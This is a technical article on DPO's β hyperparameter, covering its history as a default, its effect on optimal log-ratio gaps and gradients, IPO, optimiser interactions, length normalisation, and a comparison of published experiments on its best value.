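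Early success is a more plausible explanation. Zephyr gave people a reason to use DPO, and they copied its settings along with the method. But if success had been the main cause, the convention should have changed when Zephyr's recipe changed β to 0.01. Some users did adopt 0.01, including the developer in the Hugging Face thread and probably Anyscale, but TRL and the libraries based on it kept 0.1 as their default.

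Copying best explains the identical sentence in two companies' code, the links back to TRL, and the way two values from separate tasks became a "typical" range. It also explains why the summarisation exception disappeared, since a default can be only one number. Most likely, Rafailov and colleagues made a reasonable guess, Hugging Face built it into TRL, Zephyr made people comfortable with it, and later developers had no strong reason to change it.

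Thousands of people have trained models with the copied value of β = 0.1, and if it regularly ruined them, it would probably not have remained the default for three years. This is weak evidence that 0.1 is tolerable for ordinary chat data with summed log-probabilities, but not that it is close to the best value, because a user who runs DPO once and gets an improvement doesn't find out whether 0.03 or 0.3 would have worked better. Later sweeps have compared values of β, and in many of them a value other than 0.1 gave better results.

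If a published paper gives no β but names TRL and ordinary DPO, 0.1 is the best guess. If it refers to the Zephyr recipe or a managed service, the value could as easily be 0.01, and the configuration file is the only reliable place to check.

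## What β changes during training

Lowering β from the default of 0.1 to 0.01 makes the log-ratio gap with the lowest loss ten times as large. Any given gap then corresponds to a weaker preference, and the gradient at the start of training is a tenth as large. The larger optimal gap lets the policy move further from the reference, but the smaller gradient slows it down. The result depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the length of training.

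### The gap with the lowest loss

Suppose many people compare the same two responses and a share p of them prefer y_w. The average DPO loss on the pair is then

−p log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) log σ(−βΔ)

where Δ is the log-ratio gap. The derivative with respect to Δ is β(σ(βΔ) − p), which is zero when σ(βΔ) = p. The optimal gap is therefore

Δ = logit(p) / β, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The logit of 0.9 is 2.2. The table shows the optimal gap for a 90% preference and how much each token's probability would have to change if the whole gap came from one 200-token response, spread evenly over its tokens.

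| β | Optimal gap (nats) | Nats per token | Factor per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.022 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 0.055 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.01 | 220 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

A 12% change would be hard to notice in any one word, but a threefold change at every token would produce very different text. A 220-nat gap also can't come from the chosen response alone if the reference gives it a log-probability of −120, as in the earlier worked pairs. Because a log-probability can't exceed zero, that response can contribute at most 120 nats, and at least 100 must come from making the rejected response less likely.

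DPO trains the policy to raise the log-probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, above that of the rejected one. The gap that minimizes the loss is larger when the preference is clearer. With β = 0.1, it is about 4 nats when annotators prefer one response 60% of the time and about 46 nats when they prefer it 99% of the time.

### The assumed sharpness of preferences

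For a given gap Δ, the equation σ(βΔ) = p also predicts a weaker preference when β is smaller, as the earlier example with a 12-nat gap showed. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes β as the sensitivity of people's choices to differences in reward, with larger values meaning more deterministic choices.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) splits β into λ, the coefficient of the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, and s, the amount of noise in people's comparisons. People are assumed to prefer y_w with probability σ((r_w − r_l)/s), and repeating the DPO derivation then gives β = λ/s. The usual version sets s to 1, so β equals λ. But a β of 0.1 could also come from λ = 0.2 and s = 2, and the two cases can't be told apart from preference pairs alone. If labellers are more consistent and the penalty stays the same, β should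 be larger, so the same β can represent different penalties on different datasets.

### The size of the update

The derivative of the loss on one labelled pair with respect to the gap Δ is −βσ(−βΔ). *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls β the scale and σ(−βΔ) the saturation. At the start of training the gap is zero, so the derivative has size β/2. The table gives its size at larger gaps.

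| Gap (nats) | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.0033 | 0.027 | 0.0048 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |

At the start of training, the largest β pushes the two responses apart most strongly. By the time the gap between them reaches 50 nats, the order has reversed, and β = 0.01 pushes more than five times as strongly as β = 0.1. These two values push equally at a gap of about 31 nats.

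### Why descriptions of β contradict each other

Rafailov et al. introduce β as the parameter that controls how far the policy deviates from the reference, with a larger β meaning less deviation. He et al. describe nearly the opposite effect, with larger values producing stronger updates and smaller ones keeping the policy closer to the reference. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, also warn that a large β can make updates too aggressive.

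Rafailov and colleagues describe the optimum, while the other two descriptions fit the first steps of training. A smaller β keeps the policy closer to the reference only if training ends long before the optimum. He and colleagues' description fits their own method better, because that method gives each pair its own β between 0.03 and 0.3. Within one batch, a pair with a β of 0.3 initially has ten times the weight in the gradient of a pair with a β of 0.03.

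Feng and Yang's experiment only weakly supports their warning. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. At a fixed learning rate, accuracy was 89.72% with β = 0.1, 89.75% with 0.2 and 89.69% with 0.5. On the 40,430 question pairs in their development set, the best and worst results differ by about 24 correct answers.

Papers don't all define β the same way. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* writes the KL penalty as (1/β) · KL, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty. It helps to check whether a paper multiplies or divides the KL term by β before using its advice about β.

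### When every label is certain

As p approaches 1, logit(p) grows without limit, so no finite gap is optimal. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, concluded from this that β can stop restraining the policy entirely. If people always prefer y_w to y_l, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward difference. Because a finite penalty can't outweigh an infinite reward, the optimal policy never produces y_l, whether β is 0.01 or 100.

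The labels in a dataset are often unanimous even though people usually disagree at least a little. If 80% of people prefer y_w, three people chosen at random will all vote for it about half the time. With only one vote per pair, which is common, every pair looks unanimous.

RLHF uses the same labels, but Azar and colleagues argue that it suffers less from this problem because reward models usually underfit. Regularisation keeps their scores finite, so the KL penalty can still balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

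The argument applies to endless training, but β still matters when training is finite. With plain gradient descent on a single pair, the gap eventually grows like log(t)/β, where t is the number of steps. Training ten times as long therefore adds about 23 nats with β = 0.1 but fewer than 5 with β = 0.5. Early stopping, which Azar and colleagues mention as a partial remedy, thus limits the gap most effectively when β is large.

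A network also shares its parameters across pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can keep the gaps on those pairs small until the network memorises individual pairs. The run with β = 0.083 discussed earlier ended with a training loss of 0.005. On a single pair, that loss corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.5%, far above the rate at which labellers usually agree.

### IPO and its fixed target

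Azar and colleagues' remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). They start from a general objective, which is to maximise the average of Ψ(p) minus β times the KL divergence. Here p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a comparison distribution, and Ψ can be any function that never decreases. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing the logit for Ψ gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. The logit rises steeply as p approaches 100%, so raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases Ψ(p) more than raising it from 50% to 90%.

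IPO uses the probability itself, so these two gains count as 0.009 and 0.4. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the KL penalty keeps its influence even when labels are certain.

Suppose there are two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and people always prefer the first. IPO's optimal policy gives the first response 99% with β = 0.1, 73% with β = 0.5 and 52% with β = 5. DPO's optimal policy gives it 100% at all three values of β.

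For training on preference pairs, the objective becomes a squared error:

(Δ − 1/(2β))²

The target of 1/(2β) comes from counting each pair in both orders. The label is 1 and the target is 1/β when the chosen response comes first, and both are 0 when it comes second. The best single value for the gap is halfway between the two targets.

IPO's target gap is 5 nats with β = 0.1 and 50 nats with β = 0.01. IPO is much stricter than DPO at the same β. If 90% of labels favour one response, the optimal gap for that pair considered alone is (2 × 0.9 − 1)/(2β) under IPO, or 4 nats with β = 0.1, compared with 22 nats under DPO.

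### Objections to IPO

In October 2023, Azar and colleagues tested IPO against DPO, but only on toy problems with three or four possible responses and no language model. In one test, they trained both methods on three responses, with each pair compared once and all the comparisons consistent with one ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged on the top response at every β, whereas IPO kept some probability on the others when β was large. They also found that DPO pushes the probability of any response that never wins towards zero. This could affect many responses in real datasets, where most appear only once or twice.

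Another of their tests, which compared four responses, is less convincing. Response A beat each of the others 75% of the time. Response B won 99% of its comparisons with one rival but only 25% with each of the other two. Azar and colleagues report that, with β = 0.1, IPO favoured A and DPO favoured B. But if every pair has the same number of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, so DPO's optimum should favour A too. The reported difference must come from how they sampled the pairs or trained the policy.

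Results on language models have been less favourable to IPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on Anthropic's dialogues with either DPO or IPO substantially reduced scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. It attributes the drop to a failure of the KL penalty in both methods. The paper isn't a neutral test, because it proposes a competing method, whose scores didn't fall. Its explanation is still plausible, since a target for the gap between two responses doesn't limit changes to any other text.

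IPO also doesn't separate β from the learning rate. The published versions of its loss have the same minimum but different gradients at the start of training:

| Version | Loss | Starting gradient | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | β(Δ − 1/(2β))² | 1 | 1 |
| Kruzhilov | (Δ − 1/(2β))² | 1/β | 100 |
| *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* | (βΔ − 1/2)² | β | 0.01 |

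The last version comes from the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). With plain gradient descent, a learning rate that suits one version could be thousands of times too high or too low for another.

### How far the policy gets before training stops

The optimal gap is only reachable if training continues long enough. In August 2026, Kruzhilov proposed a simple model of where training stops. Updates on a pair become negligible once the size of the derivative, βσ(−βΔ), falls below a tolerance τ. This single number stands for the noise in the gradients, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting the derivative equal to τ and solving for the gap gives

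Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1), for β > 2τ

If β is 2τ or less, the derivative is at or below the tolerance τ when training begins. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As β increases past 2τ, the reachable gap rises to a maximum at β ≈ 4.6τ and then falls roughly as log(β/τ)/β. The usual rule that a smaller β allows more movement therefore holds only when β is above about 4.6τ.

Kruzhilov tested this by training adapters for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a dataset of about 36,000 human preference pairs. Every run used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each parameter by its gradient times the learning rate, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The measured gaps below are averages over held-out pairs, and the model's limit uses τ = 6.4 × 10⁻⁴.

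| β | KL per token | Measured gap | Limit in Kruzhilov's model | Optimal gap for a 90% preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | dead zone | 4,400 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | dead zone | 2,200 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 380 | 1,100 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 429 | 880 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 269 | 220 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 103 | 55 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 63 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 | 29 | 11 |
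| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 | 7 |

The policy moved furthest with β around 0.0025. Reducing β from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the KL divergence from 0.54 to 0.83 nats per token, but reducing it again to 0.0005 left the policy almost where it started. At the first step, the average size of the gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range, which supports the explanation.

The last column shows what limited the policy in each case. With β = 0.2, the average gap was larger than the optimum for a 90% preference. With β = 0.01, the average gap was 75 nats, a third of the optimum for a 90% preference at that β. A gap of 75 nats corresponds to a predicted preference of 68%. At the smallest values of β, the policy stayed near the reference because training made little progress toward the loss's minimum, which was very far away.

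The experiment supports the rise and fall better than the formula itself. With β = 0.001, inside the supposed dead zone, the KL divergence reached 0.35 nats per token, five times its value at β = 0.075. Kruzhilov attributes movement inside the zone to random variation in the updates and doesn't treat its edge as absolute. The measured gaps are also well below the model's limits, so Kruzhilov multiplies the curve by about 0.35 to fit them. Some shortfall is expected because the formula describes one pair, while the measurements average over many. But τ comes from the same runs the formula is meant to explain, so the agreement isn't an independent test.

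In Kruzhilov's model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate would halve τ, and would also halve the β at the edge of the dead zone and at the peak, so a peak at 0.0025 isn't a recommendation either. With SGD, comparing values of β at one learning rate therefore also means comparing different effective step sizes.

### Why AdamW hides the effect

Most DPO users won't encounter the dead zone because they train with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square. Its step is the learning rate times

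m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. Reducing β tenfold makes m and √v ten times smaller at the start of training, so their ratio stays the same. The cancellation fails only when √v is so small that ε dominates the denominator.

Kruzhilov used training logs to estimate when this happens. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, the threshold β at which ε halves the step was initially about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. For Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's dialogues, the threshold was about 10⁻⁵ and fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ as the gradients grew. Gradient clipping or a larger ε can raise the threshold, but the β values people normally use, from 0.01 to 0.2, are thousands of times higher.

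Runs with TRL and AdamW match these estimates. Over six epochs on UltraFeedback, policies with β of 10⁻⁶ or less stayed close to the reference, with training loss still near 0.693, while a policy with β = 0.001 clearly learned.

This makes Kruzhilov's warning much less relevant in practice, since the peak and the fall on its left appear in SGD runs. With AdamW, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 shouldn't slow the first steps. It does keep the weight σ(−βΔ) high for longer on pairs that the policy already orders correctly, so the policy is more likely to move further from the reference, as in the usual account of β. How far it moves before training ends still depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

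### Equal losses, different policies

The worked pairs showed that one policy has different losses at different β. Different policies can also have the same loss at different β, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. A gap Δ of 100 nats with β = 0.01 and a gap of 50 nats with β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313.

To test this in practice, Kruzhilov trained pairs of models with SGD, choosing the learning rates so that β times the learning rate was the same within each pair. The table gives the results after six epochs.

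| Data and model | β | Learning rate | Held-out loss | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 0.521 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.522 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.583 | 0.085 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.585 | 0.008 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.662 | 0.72 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.03 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.659 | 0.12 |
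| Anthropic dialogues, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 0.661 | 4.1 |
| Anthropic dialogues, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.015 | 10⁻³ | 0.659 | 1.3 |

Within each pair, the final losses are nearly equal, but one policy has moved between 3 and 10 times as far from the reference as the other. The losses of the first three pairs stayed close from the first epoch on. On Anthropic's dialogues, the losses differed by as much as 0.03 early on, so matching the product doesn't guarantee matching losses.

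The two UltraFeedback runs with Qwen3-4B also differed in response quality. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over four seeds, were 49% with β = 0.01 and 62% with β = 0.02. The β = 0.01 run had the lower held-out loss by 0.001, so choosing by loss would have selected the weaker model. The runs also used different learning rates, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of β, nor does it show which fixed value works best.

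Comparing runs with different β requires a measure that doesn't include β, such as the log-ratio gap or the KL divergence on freshly sampled responses. Kruzhilov also computes a loss from only the policy's own log-probabilities, with β set to 1 for every policy.

### A loss with a constant starting gradient

Kruzhilov proposes to remove β from the size of the update by subtracting log 2 from the DPO loss and dividing by β:

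(1/β) log((1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2)

Since β is positive and constant during a run, this loss has the same minimum as DPO's. Its derivative is −σ(−βΔ), which has size 1/2 at the start of every run. The same stopping rule then gives a gap of (1/β) log((1 − τ)/τ), which grows as β shrinks, with no dead zone or peak. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes −Δ/2, whose derivative stays at −1/2 for every pair, however large the gap. Kruzhilov's runs with β = 0 were less stable than those with a positive β.

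With SGD, this loss is equivalent to ordinary DPO with the learning rate divided by β. In a test on HelpSteer3 with β = 0.01 and eight seeds, the results for DPO and the new loss did not differ significantly. The length-controlled win rate was 54.7% for DPO and 55.5% for the new loss. Kruzhilov presents the change as a clearer way to set up and monitor training, and doesn't claim it produces better models than well-tuned DPO.

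With AdamW and an ordinary β, the new loss should hardly change the updates, but it makes the logged losses easier to compare. For the two UltraFeedback settings above, the new loss at the end of a three-epoch run was −17.5 with β = 0.01 and −9.0 with β = 0.02, which shows the larger movement at the smaller β. The gradient-clipping threshold needs attention when switching to the new loss, because gradients at β = 0.1 are ten times as large and a fixed threshold will take effect much more often.

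All of Kruzhilov's experiments train adapters on models with at most about 4 billion parameters. The factor of β in the gradient is exact for a model of any size, but the peak and the dead zone could be in quite different positions when someone trains all the weights of a larger model.

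## Choosing a fixed value of β

Published values of β run from 0.001 to about 2,500. Much of that spread arises because β multiplies different quantities in different losses, so comparing the values requires converting them to a common scale. The best values still differ between experiments after conversion, though most are below the default of 0.1.

### Sums and averages

Ordinary DPO sums log-ratios over the tokens of a response, whereas length-normalised DPO averages them, which makes the reward margin

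β · (ℓ_w / T_w − ℓ_l / T_l)

where ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and T_w and T_l are their lengths in tokens. If both responses have T tokens, this equals (β/T) · Δ. A β on averages therefore acts like β/T on sums.

If two 300-token responses have log-ratios of +6 and −24 nats, the gap between them is 30 nats, or 0.1 nats per token. Length-normalised DPO with β = 5 gives a margin of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Ordinary DPO gives the same margin with β = 5/300, or about 0.017, and a margin of 3 with the default β of 0.1.

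| Tokens per response | β = 5 on averages acts like | β = 10 on averages acts like |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The conversion is exact only when the two responses are equally long. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and a log-ratio of −30 nats, and the rejected one has 200 tokens and a log-ratio of −20 nats. The chosen response has the lower reward when log-ratios are summed, but the higher reward when they are averaged, because its average is −0.075 nats per token and the rejected response's is −0.1. Length normalisation can therefore change which pairs count as correctly ordered, and no choice of β on sums reproduces that.

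Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two families of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, use length-normalised DPO with β = 5. Length normalisation divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, so for responses of 300 tokens this is equivalent to a β of about 0.017 in standard DPO, about a sixth of the default of 0.1.

SimPO, another method for training on preference pairs, also averages over tokens, but it has no reference model. Its reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and the chosen response's reward has to exceed the rejected one's by a target γ. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, took β = 10 and γ/β = 0.3 from SimPO's official code for a comparison of methods. For 300-token responses, a β of 10 acts like 0.033 applied to summed log-probabilities, and the target corresponds to a difference of 90 nats between the sums. Only the scale is comparable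 with DPO's, because SimPO's β does not set a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

Removing the reference probabilities from the DPO loss can greatly change the best β. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with both losses and found that the best β was 0.01 for DPO and 100 without the reference. They prove that the loss without the reference corresponds to an objective in which β scales a reward for varied output instead of a penalty on KL divergence, and they suggest that the model then needs a large β to avoid degenerating.

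The numbers are even larger in image generation. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,500 as an example of the multiplier inside the sigmoid for DPO on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. The same number multiplies the gradient, so existing methods need learning rates of around 10⁻⁸. These values don't carry over to language models, because the multiplier includes the number of noise steps, typically 1,000, and applies to differences between squared prediction errors rather than to log-ratios.

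### Experiments that favoured a β below 0.1

In *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, an early set of experiments, Hugging Face ran DPO, IPO and KTO (which learns from single responses labelled good or bad) on two chat models. It tested β at 0.01 and at values from 0.1 to 0.9, but not between 0.01 and 0.1, where the best values in several later experiments lie.

Liu et al. tested values across that interval. They trained Zephyr's supervised model, based on Mistral 7B, and the supervised version of Tülu 2 7B on UltraFeedback. They followed Zephyr's recipe but kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss instead of the last one. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

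| β | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | **10.46** |
| 0.01 | **16.25** | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

The benchmark has 804 prompts, so a win rate of 15% has a sampling error of roughly 1.3 points. Mistral's gain of 2.2 points from lowering β to 0.01 is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. It is more credible because both models did better at 0.02 than at 0.1. Performance falls more steeply when β is too low. At 0.01, Tülu 2 was worse than before DPO, and at 0.005 it no longer wrote usable text. Setting β too low is therefore riskier than setting it too high, which loses only part of the gain.

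Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, found the same shape with a modified loss that counts only the 40% of tokens where the policy most needs to change. Dong trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, using a much stronger model with 10 billion parameters as the reference. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, was 18.6% with β = 0.001, 22.5% with 0.01, 21.8% with 0.02, 19.7% with 0.05 and 17.9% with 0.1. Scores on MT-Bench followed the same order but ranged only from 7.06 to 7.34. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, an article on scaling DPO, notes that researchers often regard small differences on MT-Bench as noise. Since the loss leaves out 60% of the tokens, the best β for ordinary DPO on this data could well be different.

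Dutulescu and colleagues published the most useful recent test in October 2026. They trained all the weights of Olmo 3 7B for one epoch on about 209,000 preference pairs, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and tried seven values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002. They averaged scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering rather than using a judge model. Ordinary DPO, with summed log-ratios, did best near β = 0.02, but it deteriorated quickly below that and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002.

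Dutulescu and colleagues took their starting model and all of their preference pairs from Olmo 3's own training. Olmo 3 used β = 5 with log-probabilities averaged over tokens, which is equivalent to β = 0.02 with summed log-probabilities for responses of 250 tokens. The two results therefore agree if the responses were typically about that long. However, Dutulescu and colleagues used a high learning rate of 10⁻⁵ here, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the DPO baseline in their main comparison. At the lower rate, the optimum and the collapse might both occur at a lower β.

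### Fresh pairs during training

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested lower values of β in online DPO. In this variant, the policy generates two responses to each prompt during training, a judge model picks the better one, and DPO trains on the new pair. Their standard setting was β = 0.02, a fifth of the default in Rafailov's original DPO paper.

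They trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. They measured quality with Elo ratings based on the verdicts of a separate 32-billion-parameter judge, which they had fine-tuned on Reddit votes for stories. Among measurements with a logged KL divergence, the highest rating rose from 357 with β = 0.1 to 1,122 with β = 0.002, the lowest value they tried. The policy with β = 0.1 reached about 378 at its final measurement, which has no KL figure. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of roughly 750 points means winning about 99% of comparisons. Lowering β didn't always raise the rating, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

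The logged KL divergence at these peaks was 0.06 with β = 0.1 and 0.89 with β = 0.002. Both figures come from smoothed logs, so their ratio is approximate, but the policy with the default β had evidently moved very little in the experiment's 260 steps. Longer training might have narrowed the difference in ratings.

The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. In other runs from the same project, this judge rated policies trained with one type of reward model 135 and 269 Elo points above policies trained with another type. When Raychev and colleagues showed the stories from those two comparisons to a different judge model, it preferred the stories from the higher-rated policies in only 42 of 80 cases. One of the highly rated policies began 94% of its stories with the same line. The researchers didn't repeat the β comparison with a second judge, so their result is good evidence that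 a small β helps the policy score well with the judge, but weaker evidence that readers would prefer the stories.

### Experiments that favoured 0.2 or more

Feng and Yang's small study of paraphrase detection is the only one of these experiments in which β = 0.2 did best, beating 0.1 and 0.5 by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They started from their best supervised GPT-2 model and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. A higher learning rate with the same β gave 89.61%, so the learning rate mattered at least as much as β. They ran each setting once.

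There is also reason to expect β to matter little in that task, because the response is a single label and the test checks only which of the two labels is more probable. A smaller β lets the model become more certain of its answer without changing the answer. The loss, as printed in the paper, also has no reference model, so β multiplies the difference between two log-probabilities and doesn't penalise distance from anything. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether 0.2 suits a chat model.

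Liu and colleagues found that a much larger β helped when they replaced the reference, a copy of the starting policy, with stronger models. They tried values from 0.005 to 10. Mistral 7B did best with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference and β = 1, reaching a win rate of 20.25%. Tülu 2 did best with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, also at β = 1, and reached 11.17%.

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, a large β keeps it near its starting point. Here the reference is another model, so the optimal policy at large β is close to that model, and training pulls the policy towards it. Mistral's score of 20.25% was close to the reference's 20.55%, which fits this explanation. The gain also depended on the combination of models. Tülu 2 with the Mistral reference never beat its original score and degenerated at every β of 0.1 or below, while Mistral with the Llama reference did best at 0.01.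 A user whose reference is a copy of the starting policy has no reason to adopt the value of 1.

The best case for a large β in ordinary DPO comes from Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*. They tested whether a model could learn from problems it already solves. Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote eight solutions to each of many addition and subtraction problems, and they kept the problems for which all eight were correct. The same model then compared the solutions in pairs. The solution with the most wins became the chosen response, and the one with the fewest became the rejected response.

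Hiss and colleagues trained adapters on these pairs for four epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. They then tested the models on 200 harder problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Training | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63% | 51.5% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.06% | 26% |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 6.50% | 31% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 8.75% | 38% |
| DPO, β = 2 | 12.81% | 52% |
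| DPO, β = 5 | 13.56% | 53% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.62% | 51% |

With the default β of 0.1, DPO halved the model's accuracy. Raising β to 5 brought accuracy to about 3 points above the untrained model's, but supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions still did slightly better. DPO is probably the wrong choice for pairs like these at any β.

Hiss and colleagues plausibly attribute the need for a large β to noisy labels. Both solutions in every pair were correct, and the model was poor at telling which was better. Its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.15 with those of a 30-billion-parameter model.

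They also describe their result as consistent with Tülu 3, but without accounting for length normalisation. They list their loss as "Sigmoid", the usual name for the ordinary DPO loss, and don't mention dividing by length. On that reading, their β of 5 multiplies log-ratios summed over tokens rather than averaged, so for 300-token responses it is 300 times as strict as Tülu 3's β of 5.

If their code did average log-probabilities over tokens, the experiment would support a small β instead of a large one. For solutions of 200 tokens, β = 5 would be equivalent to 0.025 with summed log-probabilities, and β = 0.1 to 0.0005. The best value would then be close to the 0.02 that Dutulescu and colleagues found, and the poor result at 0.1 would be another collapse at a very small β. The paper's description suggests that the code uses sums, but the loss function is worth checking before using a β of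 5.

### Why the best values differ

These are the experiments with unmodified DPO and an ordinary reference, together with the paraphrase study.

| Experiment | Policy and data | Learning rate | Measure | Values tried | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Zephyr's recipe | AlpacaEval 2 | 0.005 to 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues | Tülu 2 7B, UltraFeedback | Zephyr's recipe | AlpacaEval 2 | 0.005 to 0.1 | 0.02 |
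| Dutulescu and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3's preference pairs | 10⁻⁵ | 11 benchmarks | 0.002 to 0.2 | about 0.02 |
| Raychev and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, its own stories | 10⁻⁶ | Elo from a judge model | 0.002 to 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Feng and Yang | GPT-2, question pairs | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Accuracy | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hiss and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, self-judged solutions | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Accuracy | 0.1 to 5 | 5 |

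Label noise best explains the result at the bottom of the table. If the labels were random, the ideal log-ratio gap would be zero whatever the value of β. But each pair has only one label, which the model can memorise over four epochs, and β determines how far this memorisation moves the policy. With β = 5, the weight on a pair falls below 1% once the gap reaches 1 nat, but with β = 0.1 the gap has to reach about 50 nats. A large β therefore limits what the policy can learn from each label, which helps if the label is mostly noise but loses useful information if it is not.

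No experiment in the table varied only the noise, so this explanation remains untested. Hiss and colleagues came closest by changing the judge on GSM8K. DPO raised accuracy by 7.7 points with labels from the 30-billion-parameter model, by 1.5 points with labels from the model being trained, and not at all with random labels. These results confirm that label quality matters a lot for DPO, but the researchers didn't search for the best β separately for each judge.

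Response length explains some of the variation among the low values. The same change per token produces a larger gap in a longer response, so the best β on sums should fall as responses get longer. If the chat responses in UltraFeedback have around 300 tokens, the best values of 0.01 and 0.02 correspond to 3 and 6 on averages, on either side of the 5 that Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use. The stories in Raychev and colleagues' experiment could be up to about 2,000 tokens long. At 1,000 tokens, their β of 0.002 corresponds to 2 on averages, so their result is much closer to the others than it first appears.

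The amount of training matters as well. With AdamW, the learning rate times the number of updates roughly indicates how far the weights can move. This product is at most about 0.0008 for the story experiment, 0.003 for Liu and colleagues if they kept Zephyr's learning rate, and 0.016 for Dutulescu and colleagues. The best β rises in the same order, which makes sense because a policy that can barely move in the time available hardly needs a strict penalty. However, this is only a rough pattern across three projects that also differed in nearly everything else.

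On-policy data, meaning responses that the current policy has just written, may also make a small β safer. If the policy starts to produce bad text during online DPO, that text appears in the next pairs and the judge can reject it. A fixed dataset doesn't provide this correction. At β = 0.002, the online policy had its highest rating, whereas Olmo 3 lost nearly all its ability when trained on a fixed dataset. However, Dutulescu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high and trained for longer. Until someone runs both kinds of training with the same model, learning rate and number of updates, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from on-policy data.

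In the Olmo 3 experiment, a β of 0.02 also did better than 0.1 on benchmarks that have correct answers. This suggests that judge models' bias towards the style of heavily trained policies isn't the only reason low values do better.

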